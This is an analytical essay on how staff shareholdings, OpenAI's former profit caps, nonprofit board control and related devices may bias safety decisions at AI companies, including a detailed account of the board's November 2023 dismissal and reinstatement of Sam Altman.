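# Capped profits, equity pledges and nonprofit control as checks on financial bias in AI companies

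## How a financial stake could bend an AI company's judgement

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to sell, and the people who make or advise on that decision commonly own part of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, have both set up arrangements that might weaken the influence of these financial stakes. A charity controls OpenAI, which for some years capped its investors' profits. Anthropic lets trustees who own none of its shares elect part of its board, and its founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Others have proposed paying safety staff (the employees who test models for danger, research safeguards or advise on release) in ways that do not depend on the company's value.

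A safety researcher at an AI company might have to recommend whether to release a new model now or hold it back for two months of further work. She has spent three weeks testing whether the model will help someone break into computer networks. It refused most of the harmful requests but complied with a few, and in one test it did something she cannot explain. The launch is nine days away, and her manager wants her recommendation. She also holds shares in the company, most of them unvested.

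A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and, usually, a vote on who sits on the board of directors, which oversees the managers. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares that vest gradually, meaning employees come to own them in stages, commonly over about four years. Employees who leave early forfeit their unvested shares, so they gain from staying as well as from the company's success. A company's valuation is its total price, calculated as the price of one share times the number of shares. In a private company, investors set that price periodically, when they buy new shares in a funding round. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, traders reset it throughout the trading day.

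Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives them more legal room to give up a large profit for the public's sake than directors of an ordinary company, whose shareholders could complain that they had been neglected. But the legal form doesn't change what a researcher's shares pay her.

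### What the shares pay her to do

If someone owns a fraction s of a company valued at V, her stake is worth s × V. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was aiming for a $2 trillion stock market listing. At that price, 0.001% of the company (s = 0.00001) would be worth $20 million.

Her stake is worth $20 million. Its slope, meaning how much her wealth changes when V changes, matters at least as much for the release decision. Here the slope is s, so every extra billion dollars of valuation brings her $10,000, and she would lose $1 million if a two-month delay cut the price by 5 per cent. A colleague with $20 million in government bonds is just as rich but would lose nothing from the delay. Salary is more like the bonds than the shares. Anthropic advertises base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software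 engineers, according to Fore, and that pay does not grow with the valuation, though it stops if the company fails.

Shares do not always favour release, because a disaster would lower V too. Some invented figures show where the trouble lies. Suppose that a successful release adds $100 billion to V, that a disastrous one takes away $500 billion, and that a disaster also does $1 trillion of harm to outsiders whom the company never compensates. Let p be the chance of disaster. On average, release then changes her wealth, in billions of dollars, by

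s × [(1 − p) × 100 − p × 500].

She can expect to gain from a release whenever p is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. If outsiders' losses are also counted, release is worth the risk only when p is below one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If p is 12 per cent, she can expect to gain $280,000 from a release, while everyone together can expect to lose $92 billion. And because V cannot fall below zero, she loses no more money in a worse disaster than in one just bad enough to ruin the company.

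Because the fraction s multiplies everything inside the brackets, cutting her stake by nine-tenths would cut the $280,000 to $28,000 but leave the threshold at 17 per cent. She would be less tempted, but she would still gain financially by releasing at 12 per cent. A cap on profits, by contrast, leaves the slope unchanged up to some valuation and flattens it above that.

### Belief, incentive and authority

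The researcher has to estimate p from an ambiguous set of tests, which gives the money a second way to influence her recommendation. She might believe that the chance of disaster is 12 per cent and recommend release anyway, for the $280,000. Or she might decide that the unexplained test was probably a quirk of the set-up, estimate the chance at 4 per cent, and recommend release in good faith. The second case is financial bias, which is a shift, often unnoticed, in what someone believes or judges towards what pays them.

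So a safeguard can act on what people believe, on what they have reason to do, or on who can overrule them, and one that does one of these may not do the others. A penalty for concealing bad results may deter a researcher who knows she is concealing something, but it will not deter one who has convinced herself that 4 per cent is right. An overseer without shares can overrule both, provided that he learns about the odd test. If he sees only a report by people who have already explained the test away, his independence does not help much.

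### An experiment on self-serving judgement

Experiments, most of them on legal disputes, support the idea that an interest can change what people believe as well as what they choose. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published the best-known experiment as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of economics lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes the procedure.

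In an experiment, two participants received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Each knew that the other had the same pages. One played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. A Texas judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, but the participants did not know this. Before bargaining, each guessed the judge's award and wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar, which gave them a reason to forecast honestly.

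Then they bargained for real money, with $1 standing for every $10,000 in the case and the driver starting with $10. They had six five-minute rounds, and in each one both sides bid at the same time. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. A failed round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If the two never agreed, the judge's figure applied, and by then the fees had reached $25,000 a side. In real money, a pair who never agreed left with 56 cents for the motorcyclist and $4.44 for the driver. If they had settled immediately at the judge's figure, they would have left with $3.06 and $6.94.

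The experimenters varied when pairs learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the testimony and making their guesses, while others learned them afterwards, just before bargaining. All the pairs bargained with the same information and the same interests, and differed only in whether they knew, while reading, which side they would want to be right.

The pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in how the two sides perceived the case, which suggests that the bias entered during the reading. In earlier runs of the same case, pairs with widely different predictions had been more likely to end in deadlock, but a quarrelsome temperament could have caused both. Temperament cannot explain the difference in settlement rates in this experiment, because the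 experimenters produced it by changing when people learned their roles.

A later study, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), used the case with 98 business students, all of whom learned their roles before reading it. In the ordinary version, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award exceeded the drivers' by $21,783 on average, about 70 per cent of the true award, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. The remaining pairs first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their average gap was only $4,676, and 4 per cent failed to settle. In the group's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. If this carries over to AI companies, a training session on conflicts of interest would do little to reduce the researcher's bias, while requiring her to write out the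 best case against release might help more.

The direction of the 1995 effect is more certain than its size. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, and one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian comparison, which weighs rival hypotheses by how well they predict the data, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which is generous. A more cautious reading is that the effect is probably real but may be small.

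### How far this carries over to AI staff

None of these participants worked for an AI company. They had a few dollars at stake for part of a day, while the researcher may have millions at stake for years. Larger sums might deepen the bias or make people check themselves more carefully, and the experiment doesn't show which. The participants were also guessing at a number that already existed, whereas the researcher may never find out whether her estimate of p was right.

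*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that also found self-serving bias in real negotiations, between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. This weakens the objection that the bias comes from inexperience.

A harder problem is that the 1995 experiment does not separate money from role. The participant who played the motorcyclist stood to gain from a high award, but she was also on the motorcyclist's side. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that being assigned a side is enough to bias judgement. Law students with no money at stake argued a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading, then predicted the winner. Over half of those assigned to the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. In most of the classes,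 the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students to answer as a neutral, sober observer had no detectable effect.

*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012) traces this kind of distortion mainly to people playing down evidence that conflicts with the option they favour. According to Spamann, the paper also points out that the distortion persists after the role ends, and so after any motive that came with it. A company could therefore take away all of its safety researcher's shares and still leave her biased towards her employer. Her role might equally bias her the other way, since a person whose job is to find faults may come to see too many. No experiment in this line of work measures which bias is stronger in an AI company, or how much of either comes from shares.

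### Four channels

Personal wealth is the most visible way a financial stake could bend a company's judgement, and the sums have become very large. When the rocket company SpaceX listed at $1.77 trillion, roughly 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fore.

A company's need for capital can affect the judgement of employees who own no shares. AI companies must pay for the computing power to train a large model long before customers pay to use it, and investors cover the gap because they expect growth. A researcher with no shares may therefore fear that a late launch will hurt the next funding round and let a competitor she trusts less take the lead. Because that fear may be correct, it is hard to distinguish from bias.

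Money also affects who joins and who stays. Fore, citing the news outlet Axios, describes Anthropic interviewers asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly told them he would not be happy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about how such large incentives affect the company's ability to keep people who care about its mission. The interview question is sensible but a weak filter, because a candidate who wants the shares can guess the right answer. Vesting affects existing employees too, since anyone who resigns in protest gives up their unvested shares. If the doubters leave anyway, the average opinion among the remaining staff shifts towards release, even though nobody has changed their mind.

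Finally, a financial stake could bias judgement through loyalty to colleagues. At Anthropic, which had more than 2,500 employees in August 2026, a researcher who recommends delay may be costing close colleagues a house or an early retirement, and she knows this even if she owns no shares.

The devices in the chapters that follow reach these channels unevenly.

| Device | Personal wealth | Need for capital | Who joins and stays | Loyalty to colleagues |
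|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on profits | Flattens the payoff above the cap | May worsen it, if investors want more upside | May put off people who come for the money | Weakens it only once colleagues reach the cap |
| Nonprofit control, or Anthropic's Trust | Leaves staff stakes alone; overseers may hold none | Remains, though overseers can choose to forgo the money | Little direct effect | Overseers stand at some distance from staff |
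| Equity pledge | Shrinks what the giver keeps | No effect | May attract people who share the aim | Colleagues who made no pledge still gain |
| Safety pay independent of valuation | Removes the slope for those staff | No effect | Changes who applies for safety jobs | Other colleagues still gain |

No device in the table addresses every channel of financial bias. They do the least about the need for capital, since a company could adopt several of them and still depend just as much on its next investor.

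### Four questions for every device

The same four questions apply to each arrangement, at OpenAI and at Anthropic alike.

1. Whose stake does it change? Investors, founders, directors and ordinary staff hold different stakes, and a device that binds investors may leave the researcher who writes the safety report exactly where she was.

2. Does what remains still rise with valuation? This is the question about slope. It applies to institutions as well as to people, since a charity that owns shares also has more to spend when V goes up.

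3. Who can undo it? The pressure to drop a restraint grows with the amount of money it holds back. If the people who would profit from its removal also have the power to remove it, the restraint is likely to give way when V is highest.

4. Has anyone used it at a cost? A board that has only ever blocked unprofitable launches has shown very little, because a board that cared about nothing except profit would have blocked them too. The informative cases are those in which somebody gave up revenue, time or a lead over a competitor, and could have chosen otherwise.

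## OpenAI's cap on investor profits, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no products and no owners. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, and the cloud computing arms of Microsoft and Google each supplied $50 million or more in credits and discounts. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to OpenAI (2024), it had estimated by 2019 that building AGI would take around $10 billion for computing power and staff. Vanian (2019) reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that year that it would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised.

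Investors would provide that much money only for a share of the profits, and a charity cannot distribute profits to investors. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. The company could also offer researchers equity similar to a start-up's. But ordinary shares would have entitled investors and staff to a portion of all the value AGI produced, which OpenAI expected to be far more than it needed to reward them. OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and staff could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

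### Who was capped, and at what multiple

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Each limited partner negotiated its own cap on returns in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, a multiple OpenAI called commensurate with the risks. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress.

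The first round raised over $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft separately invested $1 billion a few months later. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, apparently referring to the cap offered to new investors.

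An OpenAI insider said in an interview published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, that the founders' stakes were capped too, except for Altman, who had no stake. The insider compared capped equity to a bond, because the company owes nothing more once it has paid. Both limit the payout, but a bondholder normally gets the same payment whether the borrower does well or very well, while a capped investor got more as profits rose until she reached her limit.

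### The arithmetic of the cap

Let s be the fraction of the profits to which an investor is entitled, D the total profit that the company ever distributes, I the sum she invested and c her multiple. She receives

min(s × D, c × I),

that is, whichever of the two amounts is smaller. Suppose that she invests $10 million when the company's valuation is $1 billion, which buys her 1 per cent, and that her multiple is 100. If the company distributes $50 billion over its lifetime, she gets $500 million. At $100 billion she gets $1 billion, which is 100 times her money, and the cap starts to bind. At $1 trillion she still gets $1 billion, and the other $9 billion of her 1 per cent goes to the nonprofit.

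The investor reaches her cap when D equals c times the valuation at which she invested. Her fraction s is I divided by that valuation, so s × D then equals c × I. A later investor can therefore have a much lower multiple but a higher threshold. The table compares the early investor with one who invests $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation, and also shows the early deal with a tenfold cap. All the figures are invented.

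| Investor | Share of profits | Multiple | Most the investor can receive | Total distributions before the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million at a $1 billion valuation | 1% | 100 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation | 5% | 10 | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| $10 million at a $1 billion valuation | 1% | 10 | $100 million | $10 billion |

The later investor's multiple is a tenth of the early investor's, but the company has to distribute twice as much before the later investor reaches her cap. Falling multiples were therefore weaker evidence of tighter caps than they appeared. These calculations also assume that each investor's share, s, stays fixed, whereas each new round gives new investors a share and reduces everyone else's. If later rounds halve the early investor's 1 per cent, she reaches her cap when the company has distributed $200 billion.

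So the cap changes an investor's incentive only above her threshold, where extra profit brings her nothing.

### Staff profit units

OpenAI paid employees in profit participation units. Sherwood News explains that these units entitled holders to a share of profits and replaced the stock options and restricted stock units (promises of shares) common at technology companies. Investors also held rights to profits instead of ordinary shares.

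A right to future profits has value before any profit exists if somebody will buy it. OpenAI arranged such sales through tender offers, in which outside investors offer to buy employees' holdings at a set price. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that one tender offer grew out of a process that had begun alongside talks to raise billions from Microsoft. In December 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of holdings at $210 a share, according to Fortune (2024). About 400 current and former employees stood to receive multi-million-dollar payments, and the company's valuation had doubled in a year to $157 billion.

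These employees' financial gains depended on the company's valuation, V, long before they depended on its distributions, D. A researcher deciding whether to recommend a release could expect a good launch to raise the price at the next tender offer, where she could sell units even if the company had distributed nothing. Because the cap limits the total payout on the units, a buyer would offer less for them, but only to the extent that he thought the company might reach the cap.

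A low enough cap changes an employee's incentives. If a researcher received units worth $2 million with a tenfold cap, she could never get more than $20 million from them. Once their value approached that figure, she would have little financial reason to push for a launch, but also little reason to stay or to care what happened to the company after she sold.

### Which decisions the cap could affect

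The cap had almost no effect on ordinary commercial decisions. In the first-round example, a company that expects to distribute $20 billion over its lifetime can raise that to $100 billion before its investor's incentives change. A dangerous system might appear well before then. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in about $13 billion. It had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue over the whole relationship, according to testimony that Quartz (2026) reported. Even if all of that revenue had counted towards its cap, Microsoft would not yet have recovered its investment.

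If the cap was meant to keep extreme wealth out of a few hands, it made sense to limit only the highest returns. *The OpenAI Files (2025)*, a collection of documented concerns about the company, describes the caps as a way to ensure that the proceeds would go to humanity if OpenAI built AI that could automate all human labour. A first-round investor who thinks a hundredfold return is unlikely gives up little by agreeing to forgo anything above it, so a company that adopts such a cap early can still raise money while giving the public a claim on the most extreme profits.

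The cap could also discourage some gambles. Suppose the company can either distribute $100 billion for certain or toss a coin for $300 billion or nothing. An uncapped holder of 1 per cent gets $1 billion from the safe choice and $1.5 billion on average from the coin. The first-round investor with the hundredfold cap also gets $1 billion from the safe choice, but only $500 million on average from the coin, because winning pays her no more than the safe choice does. This protection disappears with smaller sums, such as a choice between a certain $10 billion and a coin toss for $30 billion, where both holders do better on average with the coin.

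An investor who is sure to reach her cap can still gain by reaching it sooner. If money can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, $1 billion that arrives in ten years is worth $386 million today, and $1 billion that arrives in five years is worth $621 million. A cap on total profit therefore still leaves investors a reason to hurry, and many safety decisions are about whether to hurry. An investor whose share of profits would exceed her cap also has little reason to fear an ordinary setback. If a scandal cut total distributions from $300 billion to $150 billion, a first-round investor would still receive her full capped return.

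A lower cap would have affected more decisions. The technology news site TechCrunch suggested in 2019 that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals, and described the worry that the structure was "limited" in name only. In the example, a tenfold cap takes effect once investors have received $10 billion, which a successful technology company might reach, so investors would have minded it more. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared the hundredfold limit with the returns from investing early in a start-up. Such investors lose their money on many companies and depend on a few very large successes to cover the losses, and a tenfold cap would have limited those successes. OpenAI could have tried to raise its first $100 million or so on those terms, but it is unknown whether it would have succeeded.

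Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so it had a financial interest in enormous profits, most of which it would receive. Its directors could not keep that money for themselves, and OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of them to hold personal stakes in the partnership. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

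### The increase of 20 per cent a year

Evidence that the terms loosened came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, brought against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from charity. During the trial, Musk's attorney questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. In it the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote showed a 20 per cent annual increase from 2025 that could roughly double the return within four years. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided in 2026 with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

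The projected $92 billion return is about seven times Microsoft's investment. GeekWire calls the figure a projection, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target, so neither establishes that it was Microsoft's cap. But a fixed yearly rise from a set date looks more like a contract term than a profit forecast, and a sevenfold cap would fit Altman's remark about single digits. Press reports in 2023 described the same 20 per cent rise as a change to the hundredfold cap too. The trial evidence concerns only Microsoft, and it remains uncertain whether every investor's cap would have grown this way.

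Compounding makes such a clause more generous than it sounds. After five annual increases of 20 per cent, a hundredfold cap becomes 249-fold, and after ten it becomes 619-fold. The first-round investor's threshold would then have risen from $100 billion of distributions to $619 billion. Total distributions would have to grow by more than 20 per cent a year to get closer to the limit.

One advantage of the increase was that it weakened investors' reason to hurry. At the same 10 per cent rate of return, reaching the cap after it has grown for ten years is worth about $2.4 billion today to the first-round investor, compared with $1.5 billion after five years. She would do better to wait, as long as profits were large enough to fill the higher cap. But the increase also made the cap a much weaker limit on how much wealth investors could accumulate.

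### Why OpenAI abolished the caps

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing the capped claims with ordinary shares. It said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted to back it but needed conventional equity at this scale. Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. Altman gave another reason in a letter to staff in May 2025, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant effort to build AGI, but no longer did in a world of many great AGI companies. The change took effect on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its recapitalisation (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). All holders, including the nonprofit, now own ordinary shares that rise in value proportionally (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

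Altman's argument has some merit, because competition tends to hold profits down and a company with several strong rivals is less likely to collect the trillions that the caps were meant to redirect. But if the caps had become irrelevant, investors would have had little reason to want them gone. They may have objected partly because later investors, with their lower multiples, could reach a cap through ordinary success, and partly because they disliked the complexity. Neither explanation implies that the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was worthless.

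Critics focused on the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi recalls Altman saying that OpenAI might capture all future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Zvi argues that, across OpenAI's possible futures, most of the money it makes comes from profits beyond the first trillion dollars. He also quotes the Midas Project, a group critical of the restructuring, which said the caps already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows. That is true only if profits far exceed the caps. If OpenAI distributed $50 billion, the first-round investor with a 1 per cent share would keep all of it.

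Invented odds can help compare the two arguments. If OpenAI has a nine in ten chance of distributing $50 billion and a one in ten chance of distributing $5 trillion, a 1 per cent claim without a cap is worth $5.45 billion on average. With the first-round cap, the investor's part is worth $550 million, and the other $4.9 billion, about 90 per cent of the total, belongs to the nonprofit. If Altman is right about competition, and the chance of the $5 trillion outcome falls to one in a hundred, the nonprofit's part shrinks to $490 million, still nearly half the claim's value. More competition is therefore a reason to pay the nonprofit less for giving up the caps, but it would be a reason to pay almost nothing only if it made enormous profits extremely unlikely.

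In exchange, the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the new company's shares and a right to more if the share price rises far enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi's view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half.

A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that early investors had the most to gain. In March 2026 OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). At that price an uncapped 1 per cent stake would be worth $8.5 billion, while the cap would have limited the first-round investor in the example to $1 billion. Even if later rounds had diluted her stake to a quarter of 1 per cent, it would be worth $2.1 billion without the cap. The real gains depend on how many shares each capped holder received in the conversion, which could have been fewer than their old percentage implied.

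The same Advisor Perspectives column warned that investors' expectations would now push OpenAI to deploy its systems faster and less cautiously. For most decisions, the incentive probably changed less than that suggests. SoftBank was investing $30 billion at a high valuation in 2025, and a hundredfold return would have been $3 trillion. An investor that far below such a cap already gained from almost every increase in profit. Removing the caps matters more for holders whose caps were low multiples of their investment, and for choices that make extremely high profits more likely, because investors and staff now share the profits above the caps that would once have gone only to the nonprofit.

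The caps were also easy to remove. Every investor and employee who held a capped claim stood to gain from removing the limit. The nonprofit had a financial reason to keep it, but its board approved the new terms unanimously. Directors had a reason to favour the change without owning shares, because they believed that the mission required hundreds of billions of dollars, and the people who could supply the money wanted ordinary equity. OpenAI had told the public in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed. The outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and negotiated conditions before the deal closed.

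## The nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim on profits above the caps, and its board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive of the company it controlled. The board used that power on Friday 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. No other AI company's board has dismissed its chief executive while most of its members held no shares, so the episode is the best available test of whether such directors can prevail against people with a financial stake.

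### The rules in November 2023

The directors did not answer to shareholders. OpenAI wrote in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that nonprofit directors must be faithful to the nonprofit's mission, that choosing and assessing the chief executive is a particularly important part of their job, and that they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's outside investors and employees had all signed a partnership agreement that put the nonprofit's board in charge of the company and committed the company to the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

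The 2019 limits on directors' own financial stakes also still applied. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where financial interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) stated that its independent directors held no equity. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president, had stakes in the company. Altman, the sixth director, said he had none.

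The three independent directors were not a majority of the six-member board. They needed a fourth vote, which came from Sutskever, who owned equity. If the board had treated the dismissal as a conflict between money and mission, Sutskever and Brockman could not have voted, and the independent directors would have outvoted Altman three to one. Toner has said that four directors made the decision, which suggests that the board did not apply the conflict rule.

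Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had a veto over some decisions. According to GeekWire, the 2019 partnership agreement required the limited partners to approve changes to the company's structure, payouts, mergers and dissolution. Votes were in proportion to contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. The board could still replace the chief executive without Microsoft's approval.

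### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. In a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said that removing Altman had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

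On Thursday night the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was dismissed and immediately published an announcement. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Fortune, citing Axios, reported that Microsoft was told one minute before the news became public, while the court exhibits that GeekWire examined suggest that Murati called the company 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board but wanted to keep as an employee, resigned within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

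On Saturday Microsoft prepared the legal papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the staff's pay and unvested equity. That weekend OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

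On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team, and the company soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

The staff letter followed on Monday 20 November. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed it. They threatened to join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal.

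Altman, the remaining directors and Shear spent Tuesday negotiating over a new board. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board consisted of technology executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to stay. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and the new directors were to oversee an investigation into his removal.

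### The directors' reasons and the WilmerHale review

Toner gave her fullest public account in 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also accused him of several times giving them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so that they could not tell how well those processes worked. In October 2023 two executives described their own experiences with Altman to the board and sent supporting screenshots. McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Altman rejected these descriptions at the trial, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

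Several people had independently come to distrust Altman, but the board's written case had weaknesses. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the other people he named. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

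The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had not expected to destabilise the company.

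OpenAI did not publish a full report. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* summarises a 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that the review had focused on narrow questions of possible criminality and that its results had been delivered orally. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but could not judge the investigation itself.

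The review's conclusion is more consistent with Toner's account than it first appears, because a board that dismisses a chief executive over lost trust can be acting partly on distrust of what he told it about safety. But the directors were not trying to stop a particular release, and nobody has shown that they gave up revenue to prevent a specific danger. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether their power worked than of how they would have used it on a hard safety question.

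### Did money reverse the decision?

Employees had an unusually immediate reason to worry about money because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for their holdings. The offer would value OpenAI at at least $80 billion, compared with $27 billion in a similar sale about six months earlier, according to The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer*. By the time Altman returned, The Information was reporting a valuation of $86 billion and a sale of up to $1 billion, possibly more. If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Units worth $1 million in the earlier sale would have been worth about $3.2 million, ignoring dilution. Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman was reinstated, and OpenAI later opened it to former employees, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Expands $86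 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, argues in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the employees of course wanted Altman back, because they all had a financial interest in the for-profit company. Toner also mentions the tender offer, but as one motive among several. She said some employees were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their teams, feared for their jobs or cared about the work.

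These motives are hard to separate because they led to the same action. Suppose an employee held units worth $3.2 million and thought OpenAI had a 50 per cent chance of collapse without Altman and a 5 per cent chance with him. If a collapse would make her units worthless, his return was worth about $1.4 million to her. A colleague with the same beliefs who cared only about OpenAI's mission would also have wanted him back. The bargaining experiments suggest that the units might even have influenced the first employee's estimate of the danger without her noticing. In that case, she would sincerely have said that she was signing for the mission.

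Some evidence suggests that money was not the whole explanation. Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and while the share sale was still pending. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Loyalty explains such early departures better than a wish to protect the share sale does, though senior researchers could also expect well-paid work at whatever Altman did next. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not say what it was worth, so it is unclear how much he was prepared to lose. He said he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction.

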